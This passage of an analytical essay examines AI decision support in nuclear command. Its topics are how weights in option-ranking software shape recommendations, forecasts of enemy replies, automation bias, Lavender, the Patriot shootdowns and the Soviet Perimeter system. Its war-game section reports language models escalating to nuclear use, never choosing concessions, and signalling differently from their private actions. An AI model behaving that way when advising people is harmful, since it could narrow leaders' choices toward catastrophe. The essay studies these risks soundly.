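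But removing a target also involves a judgement about what the war is for, or about what has already happened in it. If the program wrongly marks a missile base as destroyed, the base disappears from the plan and the president sees an option that looks complete. To find the mistake, someone would have to ask to see the targets the program left out.

Leaders may also come to approve more than they can examine. Vaddi imagines a president who approves "option 1A", after which autonomous weapons already in the region attack their targets without separate approval for each. He stresses that no American nuclear delivery system works this way and that his scenario is some thirty years ahead. But even without autonomous weapons, a president who approves an option by name also approves every detail that a computer program has filled in.

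### How a weight can decide the ranking

Suppose a program scores three responses to an attack from 0 to 1 on damage limitation (how much the response would reduce the harm the enemy can still do) and on escalation avoidance. Waiting gets 0.2 for damage limitation and 0.9 for escalation avoidance, a limited strike gets 0.6 and 0.5, and a large strike gets 0.9 and 0.1. These scores are invented, and real software would probably use many more factors.

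The program ranks the options by giving each a single score. A common method is a weighted average, *wD* + (1 − *w*)*E*, where *D* is the damage limitation score, *E* is the escalation avoidance score, and *w* is the weight on damage limitation. With a weight of 0.4, waiting scores 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.62.

| Option | Damage limitation | Escalation avoidance | Total at *w* = 0.4 | Total at *w* = 0.55 | Total at *w* = 0.7 |
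|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.2 | 0.9 | **0.62** | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Limited strike | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.54 | **0.56** | 0.57 |
| Large strike | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.54 | **0.66** |

Waiting ranks first when the weight is 0.4, and the large strike ranks first when it is 0.7. The enemy, the weapons and the likely damage are the same in both columns, so whoever set the weight, perhaps years earlier and far from the White House, has largely made the choice.

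The recommendation can also change suddenly as the weight given to damage limitation increases. Waiting ranks first below 0.50, the limited strike ranks first between 0.50 and about 0.57, and the large strike ranks first above that. Two careful engineers could easily disagree by 0.1 about the weight, which in this example would be enough to change the recommendation from waiting to a large strike.

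The same six scores can put any of the three options first, depending on the weights and on how the designer combines the scores. A weighted average lets a very good score make up for a very bad one, which is how the large strike can rank first with only 0.1 for escalation avoidance. A more cautious designer might rank each option by its worse score. This method needs no weights, and it would put the limited strike first with 0.5, ahead of waiting with 0.2 and the large strike with 0.1.

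Leaving an option out has a stronger effect than ranking it low. Suppose the designers decide that a response that barely limits damage isn't worth a president's time, so they have the program remove any option that scores below 0.3 on that measure. Waiting falls below the cutoff, so the program removes it. At a weight of 0.4, the program now recommends the limited strike, which scores 0.54, and the screen doesn't show that waiting would have scored 0.62.

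Human advisers also give some goals more weight than others, and they rarely say how much. A commander who has spent a career preparing to limit damage may favour that goal without noticing. An advantage of this kind of software is that a weight written into a program is easier to find and challenge. The display could show the president that the program recommends waiting if damage limitation gets less than half the weight and striking if it gets more. That would return the value judgement to the president, who has the authority to make it.

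This remedy works only if the program has a weight to show. A language model that reads the same reports and recommends a limited strike has no such number to look up. The wording of the question, its training examples and the order of the documents may all have affected its answer. It can explain its priorities fluently, but the explanation may not match what produced the recommendation.

### What Strategic Command has asked for

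American commanders mostly describe decision support as a way to save time. In October 2024 General Cotton, Correll's predecessor, told a conference that Strategic Command was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools" for complex, time-sensitive situations. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) also quotes him saying in a talk the following month that if a president told him what he wanted to do, he would rather come back with options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours.

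Cotton wanted machines to help with planning, not decision-making, and mentioned intelligence products and the status of his forces as suitable areas. He also promised that his headquarters would never have a WOPR, the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*. But the line between planning and deciding is less clear than he suggested, because planning produces the options the president chooses from.

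Faster planning could well give a president more freedom. If Strategic Command could build a new option in two minutes, even a president facing a missile attack could reject the prepared plans and order a new one. But planners would have far less time to look for errors, since people spend some of the hours Cotton wants to save checking each other's work. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, recommends using AI to support decisions without necessarily speeding them up. In a war that lasts for days, this would mean giving the saved hours to the people who examine the plan.

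Correll has continued in the same direction. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that he told an intelligence conference that AI could provide decision-support tools and wargaming systems to model missions quickly, but would not replace people for key decisions. He also said that the first country to fully harness AI responsibly for sensing, planning, and command and control would have "a profound, possibly existential advantage", though he admitted that the United States was not yet where it needed to be. Salem's *STRATCOM* reports that, at Strategic Command's annual Deterrence Symposium, he listed the integration of AI and autonomous systems as part of the current modernisation, alongside new nuclear command and communications equipment.

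None of these officials has described a program that ranks nuclear options, and it is unclear how close anyone is to building one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* lists decision-support tools among the first expected uses of AI in nuclear forces. But Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon for now. The department is concentrating instead on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and it has already used AI to help plan operations in Iran.

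In a war between nuclear-armed states, conventional planners help decide which bases to hit and how hard, and those attacks affect whether the enemy turns to nuclear weapons. A tool that ranks conventional strikes can therefore narrow a president's choices before anyone consults the nuclear plans.

There also seem to be few rules about what such tools may do. Futurism reports that Jon Wolfsthal, then director of global risk at the Federation of American Scientists, told Politico that as far as his organisation could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether or how to integrate AI into nuclear command. Classified guidance may exist. If it doesn't, the people who build or buy a tool may end up setting its weights.

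Lin (2025) suggests some features of lower-risk uses of AI in nuclear forces, including small consequences if something goes wrong and enough time for people to review the output. Peacetime planning allows enough time, since officers can spend months examining a proposed option. But a mistake could have large consequences, because a president with only minutes to decide will depend on whatever those officers approved. Lin also argues that judging the risks requires considering a country's nuclear posture. A mistake in a prepared option matters most in a country that may have to use that option within minutes.

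### Forecasting the enemy's reply

The table in the ranking example listed escalation scores without explaining where they came from. In practice, they would have to come from a prediction of what the enemy would do, which is the part of the job some strategists most want help with.

In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, argues that the Pentagon should build models of Chinese decision-making. The models would use profiles of individual leaders, assumptions about China's objectives, the forces on each side, and how much each side believes is at stake. Planners would describe a possible American strike, and the model would estimate how likely each Chinese response was.

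His example is an American attack with conventional weapons on a naval base on Hainan island. The model might give the following forecast, in which the figures are hypothetical.

| Chinese response | Probability |
|---|---|
| Large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan | 68% |
| No response | 20% |
| A nuclear strike on the American base in Guam | 10% |
| A nuclear strike on Hawaii | 2% |

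Peters would also use the model after a Chinese nuclear attack. If the president ordered a nuclear response that would not widen the war, a commander could have the model calculate which of several strikes was most likely to end the conflict and which was most likely to bring a full-scale nuclear reply. Peters insists that the result should be only "a single input" and that AI should never have the authority to choose targets or courses of action. He argues that nuclear strategy depends on anticipating an adversary in situations with almost no precedent, so if a model can do this better than people, it would be irresponsible not to use it.

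Designers must still decide what counts as escalation before they can turn this precise-looking forecast into an escalation score. If escalation means any nuclear response, the Hainan strike has an 88% chance of avoiding it and would score 0.88, almost the same as waiting in the earlier example. If escalation also includes large conventional attacks on Guam and Japan, the chance of avoiding it falls to 20% and the score to 0.20. A commander who saw only the score might not know which definition the designers had used.

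More seriously, nobody can check the probabilities against experience. Suppose the real chance of a nuclear strike on Hawaii were 10% rather than 2%. Nine out of ten such crises would still end without a strike, and the 2% forecast would seem right. Thirty comparable crises without a strike would be fairly good evidence against the higher figure, since at 10% that would happen only about 4% of the time, but there has never been even one war of the kind Peters describes. A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain can learn from thousands of days, while a model of nuclear war would have to be based on evidence from other kinds of conflict and on its designers' assumptions.

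Military exercises only partly fill this gap in the evidence. A research proposal from the Air Force's nuclear command, in Air University's *Modernizing Nuclear Wargaming, Simulation Realism, and the Lessons Learned Pipeline*, notes that in many simulations the organisers either step in to prevent escalation or stop the game as soon as nuclear hostilities begin. Those games therefore give no evidence about the later exchanges, which Peters's model would have to predict.

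Human experts' forecasts of nuclear war are just as untested as a model's, and an adviser who calls a nuclear response "unlikely" may mean anything from 1% to 30%. A model at least gives a figure that others can question. But Peters's conclusion depends on the model predicting better than people, and no one can currently test whether it does.

Simulation has a more modest use that doesn't depend on accurate probabilities. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that leaders are unlikely to get reliable predictions but could get a much fuller picture of what might happen. Analysts could simulate many crises and see which strategies fail when they change an assumption, such as how much an enemy values a particular island. If a limited strike looks safe only when China's leaders believe it will stay limited, that is useful to know even though nobody can say how likely they are to believe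 it. For this purpose, a list of the assumptions that would reverse a recommendation is more useful than a probability such as 68%.

### Language models in war games

Researchers have begun to study how language models behave in simulated crises, usually by having them play the leaders. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises the early results. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. By Payne's account, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

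In 2025 Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros studied almost 32,000 decisions by models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, a game in which each player chooses whether to cooperate with the other or exploit them. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this badly hurt their scores. Anthropic's Claude was more flexible.

Payne, who works at King's College London, then moved from this abstract game to nuclear crises. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War. One had better technology, while the other had stronger conventional forces and a leader with a high tolerance for risk. Each model played six games against each of its rivals and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

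On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The actions were described only in words, without numbers to show which were more extreme. Occasionally the simulation replaced an action with a more escalatory one to represent an accident, and only the side that had made the move was told.

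| Model | Made nuclear signals | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

There were so few games that a different outcome in one would change any of these figures by about seven percentage points. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident escalated a lower but already extreme choice. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

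In Payne's main results, both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts and demonstrations, in 95% of games. Peters cites the study loosely, as showing that AI used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated conflicts. Each model used them less often than that, although the share of games in which at least one side did so could be higher than any single model's rate.

The effect of deadlines matters more for decision support than the overall rates do. Twelve of the games had a time limit. In the games without one, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every match against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of its matches. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario, because he built the time limits into particular stories. Even so, an official who had tested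 the model only on open-ended crises would have underestimated how aggressive its recommendations might be in a launch-on-warning crisis, where the deadline is built in.

The framing of the scenario seems to work somewhat like the weight in the ranking example. But although an engineer can look up a weight of 0.7, nobody can tell from reading a scenario how far a sentence about a deadline will move a model's choice.

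None of the models chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, however small, even when it was losing. The mildest action they took was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of their choices. A planning tool with the same tendency might leave options that end a crisis by giving something up off the president's list. Payne suggests that training may have made escalation easier to learn than giving way, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. Futurism reports that Jacquelyn Schneider, who has run war games with language models at Stanford University, told Politico that researchers don't really know why the models respond as they do.

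The games also give a rough idea of how well models predict an opponent. Payne scored actions on a scale where nuclear signals begin at 125, tactical nuclear use begins at 450 and all-out war is 1,000. Claude's predictions missed by 85 points on average and Gemini's by 149, which Payne considers generally accurate. But when the models underestimated an opponent, they missed by an average of 135 to 179 points, and some of the worst mistakes came as a deadline approached. In one game, Claude was far ahead with one turn left. It took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakening resolve and predicted a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

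In a real war, a model could predict an adversary well for weeks and still fail when the adversary changes its behaviour, which is when the prediction matters most. The evidence is indirect, because it comes from models predicting each other rather than human leaders.

Critics object that simulated games are weak evidence of how states would use AI. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that such studies put AI in a position it does not hold. It says the results would apply only if a leader asked an AI for advice on a nuclear strike or had already handed over the decision, and it considers either extremely unlikely. Payne's results also call for caution because he used general-purpose models, not military planning tools. He had them play rival leaders trying to win a contest, and the models risked nothing by using nuclear weapons.

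These are good reasons not to treat 86% as an estimate of how often a fielded system would recommend nuclear use. The claim that leaders won't seek advice from AI is weaker. A machine's advice can reach a president who never consults one, because a planner can use it to prepare options that a commander then briefs as the staff's work. Peters openly proposes something close to this, and Correll wants wargaming systems that support leaders' objectives. The evidence still lacks an experiment that puts a model in the role of adviser, gives its options to experienced officials, and measures how their choices change.

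Success in war games could make officials more willing to rely on these systems. In *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, Johnson expects that once AI can handle complex war games as well as people do, planners will be more inclined to treat its decisions as equal or superior to human ones, even when they can't follow the reasons. Payne's results show why winning would be a poor test. Claude won 67% of its matches, the best record of the three models, and also used tactical nuclear weapons most often.

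## Why people accept machine advice under time pressure

A machine's recommendation becomes a decision when someone approves it. An officer or a president can refuse, but four things make refusal less likely. People may trust the machine too much, have too little time to check it, lack the skill to do the work themselves, or expect more blame for wrongly overriding it than for wrongly following it. The evidence on all four comes from outside nuclear command, mostly from simple experiments, air defence and conventional targeting.

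### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or despite contrary evidence. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to do nothing because the machine gave no alert. An officer in a warning centre might pass on a false alarm because the screen shows high confidence, or dismiss a worrying report from the field because the screen shows nothing.

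Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias can lead even "otherwise knowledgeable users" into obvious errors. Better software can make the bias worse. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a 2016 review which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone who checks a program that is right 99 times in 100 will usually find no mistakes and may reasonably start to check less.

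The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people trust their own judgement over a machine's advice even when they have evidence that the machine is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

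Sometimes people should not override a machine. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) notes that the US Navy instructs F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from a carrier. The flight computer sets the aircraft's angle, and a pilot who tries to correct it makes a crash more likely. Frequent overriding is therefore no proof of good judgement, which means overriding the machine when it is wrong and accepting its advice when it is right.

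### An experiment in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024) tested how readily people change their minds after receiving advice. In the study, 9,000 adults decided from a picture whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. There were 1,000 participants each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

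Participants first did five practice rounds with no time limit and learned after each whether they were right. They then did ten rounds in which some of the aircraft's features were hidden and they had either ten or seven seconds to answer. After most answers they received advice, which they were told came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They were also told that this adviser had either been extensively tested or was still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep their answer or change it.

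People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Moderate knowledge of AI therefore seems to make people more willing to follow its advice, while extensive knowledge seems to make them less willing. Confidence in their own ability also mattered. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got every round right.

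In the harder rounds, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answers after AI advice. Time pressure could explain this, but these rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

The differences were modest, and people kept their own answer more than three-quarters of the time. Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right. When the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively, people were more likely to follow a human than an AI. Some apparent deference to machines may therefore be a willingness to take advice from anyone who seems qualified.

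### West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country study who had attended university and were 25 or younger. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the picture against a guide.

| Measure | Cadets | General public |
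|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds where that advice was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

On both measures, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The adjusted figures account for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. Their 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, do not overlap.

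The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how reliable the adviser was supposed to be. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time for a well-tested adviser and 4.6% for one still in testing, while the public's rates were almost the same for both. The cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's possible benefits but less inclined to believe it is more accurate than people.

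These results are important evidence against the idea that military people will simply do what a machine recommends. Kahn and colleagues had given good reasons to expect that officers would, including pressure to decide quickly and a possible lack of technical knowledge. They describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. On this evidence, young officers with some AI education can be much harder to mislead than their civilian peers.

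It is less clear why the cadets did better. The public scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing between friend and enemy, and people who cannot tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the adjustment for practice scores, so this difference in skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Training may have helped, but the academy's selection of students and the three years between the surveys could also have contributed. The cadets were volunteers who received a little course credit, and nobody's life depended on their answers. The experiment also could not test whether they would miss a threat if the machine failed to alert them to it.

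Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that both groups were more prone to algorithm aversion than to automation bias. But these percentages seem to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and only about half of that advice was correct. Taken literally, they would mean that people rejected about nine-tenths of the correct advice. The count probably includes many people who had already given the right answer and so had nothing to change. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how common aversion is.

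### Too little time to check

Even an unbiased person must accept or reject advice blindly if there is no time to examine it. The best-known recent example is the Israeli military's reported use of AI to choose targets in Gaza, though the facts are disputed.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that a system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspected militants. Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), an account of his article, says that the army let officers adopt the system's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. One source said he usually spent about "20 seconds" on a target, just to make sure it was male, and that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". Fortune (2024) adds that the system scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, that as many as 37,000 people were on its list at one point, and that intelligence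 officers knew it was only 90% accurate. +972's sources were unnamed, and Fortune could not verify their claims.

If these numbers are right, the length of the list largely explains why the checks were so short. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, while half an hour each would take 18,500 hours, or more than nine years of full-time work for one person. At an error rate of 10%, about 3,700 of the names would be mistaken, and checking only that a target was male would catch few of them.

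The Israeli military denies the central claim. The Washington Times (2024) quotes its statement that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" and that its information systems are "merely tools for analysts". The military also told The Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack, according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* quotes the military as saying that analysts must examine each target independently. An intelligence official cited by NZ Herald said an officer has to sign off on any recommendation, and the military said its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced collateral damage.

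The two sides disagree about what Lavender is and how carefully analysts checked its output. Requiring an officer to sign off on every recommendation does not ensure a careful check, because signing can take 20 seconds. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the evidence suggests a greater concern with speed than accuracy, but that outsiders cannot fully check the claims without access to the systems.

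Kahn and colleagues think reports that people had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty commanders had chosen to accept under Israel's rules of engagement. If so, it is a poor example of automation bias but still matters for human control. If commanders decide in advance that analysts may rely on a list, an analyst who approves names quickly is following policy, and better training would change very little.

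### Where the saved time goes

In recent wars, commanders seem to have used the time saved by faster analysis to act sooner or to make more decisions. Kahn suggests that faster analysis should instead leave more time for checking, because people could hand technical details to a machine and spend more of their time on higher-level choices, such as whether an attack would be lawful.

The American Maven Smart System combines intelligence data and helps identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in an Army corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. During the 2026 war with Iran, US commanders reportedly received information in minutes that used to take hours or days, and American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short period. Much of the saved time evidently went into hitting more targets sooner, though this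 does not show how long anyone spent on each target.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to set limits on military AI, explains that the side that can observe, decide and act faster has an advantage in a fight. If software saves a commander an hour, taking that hour to think may lose the advantage. The commander will feel more pressure to hurry if the enemy has similar software.

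Faster analysis is more likely to lengthen deliberation when the deadline is fixed and the number of decisions stays the same. For example, a president might have twelve hours to answer an ultimatum, and the staff might need six of them to prepare a plan. If software cuts the preparation to one hour, the president has eleven hours to consider the plan instead of six. But the president loses those five extra hours if officials bring the decision forward because the plan is ready.

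Nuclear decisions have one advantage over conventional targeting, because a president would make only a few of them rather than work through a list of thousands. The fear of losing weapons to a first strike works against this advantage. Leaders whose forces could survive an attack can use the time a machine saves to examine their doubts, while leaders who expect to lose their missiles may use it to launch earlier. Blair's timeline shows that there is little time to save during a missile attack.

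Americans for Responsible Innovation propose that US law require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence and waivers for commanders. This could stop people from approving attacks purely by reflex, but participants in the aircraft experiments had seven or ten seconds, and some still followed wrong advice. For anything as complicated as a nuclear option, the minimum would have to be long enough for someone to find and read the underlying evidence.

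### Loss of skill and the Patriot shootdowns

More time helps people only if they know what to look for. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US crews of the Patriot air defence system fired on eleven targets. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the other two were a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Three airmen died in the two aircraft.

In the first case, the Patriot software wrongly classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew fired in self-defence. A Royal Air Force inquiry reported by FlightGlobal found that the equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had failed without anyone noticing. Parts of the Patriot battery's communications system had not yet reached the region, so the crew was working alone.

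Commanders responded by putting the launchers on standby so that a person would take a second look before the system could fire. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this failed. Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and the officer in charge ordered the crews to bring their launchers to "ready". The officer meant only to prepare, and did not know or did not remember that this required step would let the system fire, because the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, and its interceptor, searching for a ballistic missile that did not exist, homed in on the F/A-18.

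John Hawley, an Army psychologist who led an assessment of the shootdowns, traced them to decisions made years earlier. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that tests had already shown the system could misidentify aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover this. The Army had encouraged "trusting the system without question", drilled crews in routines and often put inexperienced people in key positions. Over about 25 years, the crews' work had changed "by degrees" from operating the system to supervising it.

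Officers had also lost some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft because twelve years of training had focused on ballistic missiles, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Hawley adds that the Army reduced training and used less experienced crews after the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot seemed to have done well. He argues that people who mostly watch a machine are slower to notice a problem and take over, and that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. Simulators can help, but it is hard to train people for the extreme situations in which they would most need their skills.

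Hawley and the Army drew their conclusions after the shootdowns and did not compare similar crews who had and had not kept in practice, so their findings do not prove that disuse was the cause. Some of the missing skills may never have been taught. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, agreed that operators had learned to trust a largely automatic system, but it also blamed unreliable identification equipment and poor communication between air defence units.

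The Board considered Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success. The crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. Crews who distrusted the system might have saved the two aircraft but let a missile through. Hawley also warns against trusting the system too little, because a large missile attack could overwhelm people who insist on approving every step.

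The Army had used Patriot's automation in the wrong environment. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built for nuclear war, to intercept the first wave of missiles at the edge of space. In Iraq, friendly aircraft made about 41,000 flights, and there were only nine missiles to intercept. If the software had mistaken one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile, there would have been about as many false alarms as real missiles.

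People in nuclear command have even fewer chances to practise on real events. The general who asked for Hawley's assessment described air defence as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Officers who watch for a nuclear attack may go a whole career without facing a real one. Planning skills could fade too. If software prepares the attack options for ten years, few officers may be left who have built one themselves and can recognise a bad one.

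### Blame for overriding the machine

An officer with the time and skill to spot an error may still decide that overriding the machine is too great a personal risk. Let *q* be the officer's estimate of the chance that the machine is wrong, *F* the blame for following the machine when it is wrong, and *O* the blame for overriding it when it is right. An officer who wants to avoid blame will override only if *qF* is greater than (1 − *q*)*O*, or equivalently, if *q* is greater than *O*/(*O* + *F*).

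If wrongly following the machine and wrongly overriding it bring equal blame, the officer overrides it whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right. If wrongly overriding it brings four times as much blame, the officer overrides it only when more than 80% sure that it is wrong. An officer who is 70% sure will then follow the machine, even without overestimating its reliability.

This explanation has less evidence behind it than the others. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological studies in which people blamed harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. Following a recommendation may feel more like inaction than overriding it does. But those studies did not measure how military organisations treat officers who reject a machine's advice.

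In the Patriot case, by contrast, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had failed to stop the engagement of the F/A-18 after launch, according to Hawley. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The recommendation suggests that following the machine does not reliably protect people from blame. The risk of blame might not have influenced the officer's choice, however, because the crew expected the system to be right.

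The harm from each mistake can be as unequal as the blame. According to a 2004 course presentation published by MIT OpenCourseWare, a missile that Patriot crews missed could kill thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. If a missed missile would kill 1,000 people and a mistaken shot ten, a crew trying to save the most lives should fire whenever the chance of a real missile is above about 1%. Crews who seem to trust the machine too much may sometimes be responding reasonably to unequal risks.

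In nuclear command, the effect of blame would depend on the person's job. A warning officer would be blamed more for dismissing a real attack than for passing on a false alarm, because passing it on follows procedure. Stanislav Petrov took the course that was riskier for him when he reported a malfunction in 1983. For a president, believing a warning may lead to a launch and doubting it means waiting, so fear of blame could favour restraint if people judge harmful action more severely than harmful inaction. Blame is therefore more likely to distort what a president hears than to push the president towards launching.

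### From operators to presidents

The experimental findings apply most directly to people whose work resembles the tasks in the experiments. Warning officers and imagery analysts also classify objects quickly, often with a machine's help, and many of them are junior. Horowitz and Kahn describe aircraft identification as work for fairly low-level personnel "rather than elites working in the White House". They defend using members of the public as subjects by arguing that ordinary people's decisions are often a good guide to those of elites. That may be true of general habits of thought, but it has not been shown for nuclear decisions.

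Senior commanders' decades of experience might make them more sceptical than cadets. It might also make them less sceptical, because most of it came before modern AI. Kahn and colleagues say that researchers still need to test mid- and late-career officers, sergeants, and members of other services.

Presidents differ even more from the people in these experiments. The Horowitz and Kahn study cites research suggesting that people become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise, and nuclear decisions have the highest stakes. But it also found that people with a moderate knowledge of AI were the most willing to follow it, which could describe many political leaders. It is not known which effect would be stronger in a real crisis.

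Participants in the nine-country study were more likely to follow a well-tested human adviser than a well-tested AI. A machine's advice might therefore be more persuasive when a general presents it as the staff's work than when it appears on a screen.

The findings on junior staff also matter to presidents, because a general may be unable to answer a president's doubts if those staff accepted the machine's work without checking it.

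## Responses set in advance to follow when conditions are met

In conditional automation, people approve an action or a transfer of authority in advance, and it follows once set conditions are met. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation too readily at least does so after the warning has arrived, whereas here the approval comes before it. A fire sprinkler works this way, since the owner decides years ahead that water should flow when the air gets hot enough, and nobody makes that decision during the fire.

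In a response set in advance, someone arms it, certain conditions must be met, an action follows, and someone may be able to stop it. In nuclear command, a president or a general staff might arm it, and the conditions might include an explosion on home soil or a broken communications link. The action could be a launch, an alert, or a transfer of launch authority to an officer who must then decide whether to launch.

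Whoever activates a preset response has to decide without knowing the facts of the crisis. Suppose a leader orders in advance that missiles be launched if a nuclear weapon explodes in the capital and nobody answers at the central command post. The leader has an enemy's surprise attack in mind, but a terrorist's bomb or an accident with one of the country's own warheads would meet the same two conditions. Someone deciding at the time could ask why only one weapon had gone off, but the order requires a launch whether one weapon explodes or many.

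A second condition also adds less protection if one event can meet both. An explosion near a command post will probably cut its communications too, so losing contact adds little evidence beyond the explosion itself. Two warning sensors that share software have the same weakness.

### How Perimeter was meant to work

The Soviet Union built the best-known example, Perimeter, because its leaders feared that an American strike would kill them or cut them off before they could order retaliation. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes the steps that led to it. In peacetime, Soviet strategic forces could not physically carry out a launch order. If the early-warning system reported an attack, a duty officer at the General Staff would connect the political and military leaders by conference call. If the leaders agreed, they would use portable terminals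 to send a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order.

The same command authorised at least one reserve command post to issue the launch order itself, but only after the post had confirmed that nuclear weapons had exploded and established that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone. Thompson, in *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*, adds that ground-based sensors would detect the explosions. If contact with the leaders survived, the decision stayed with them.

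The human decision was whether to send the preliminary command. Podvig points out that this command was not a launch order, so the threshold for sending it was "not prohibitively high". Leaders unsure about an alarm could send it as a precaution and wait for more evidence. If they then died, the command they had sent as a precaution would authorize a nuclear strike.

The last step used rockets that carried radio transmitters. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) reconstructs a test from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. On 13 November 1984, the General Staff sent a message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow, including part of the codes that unlock the missiles. The station passed a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within range of missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed the order,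 and one missile launched toward a target area in Kamchatka. In a war, the rockets would have flown over the missile fields for about thirty minutes, sending orders directly to the missiles without any action by the local crews.

### What the officers in the bunker could decide

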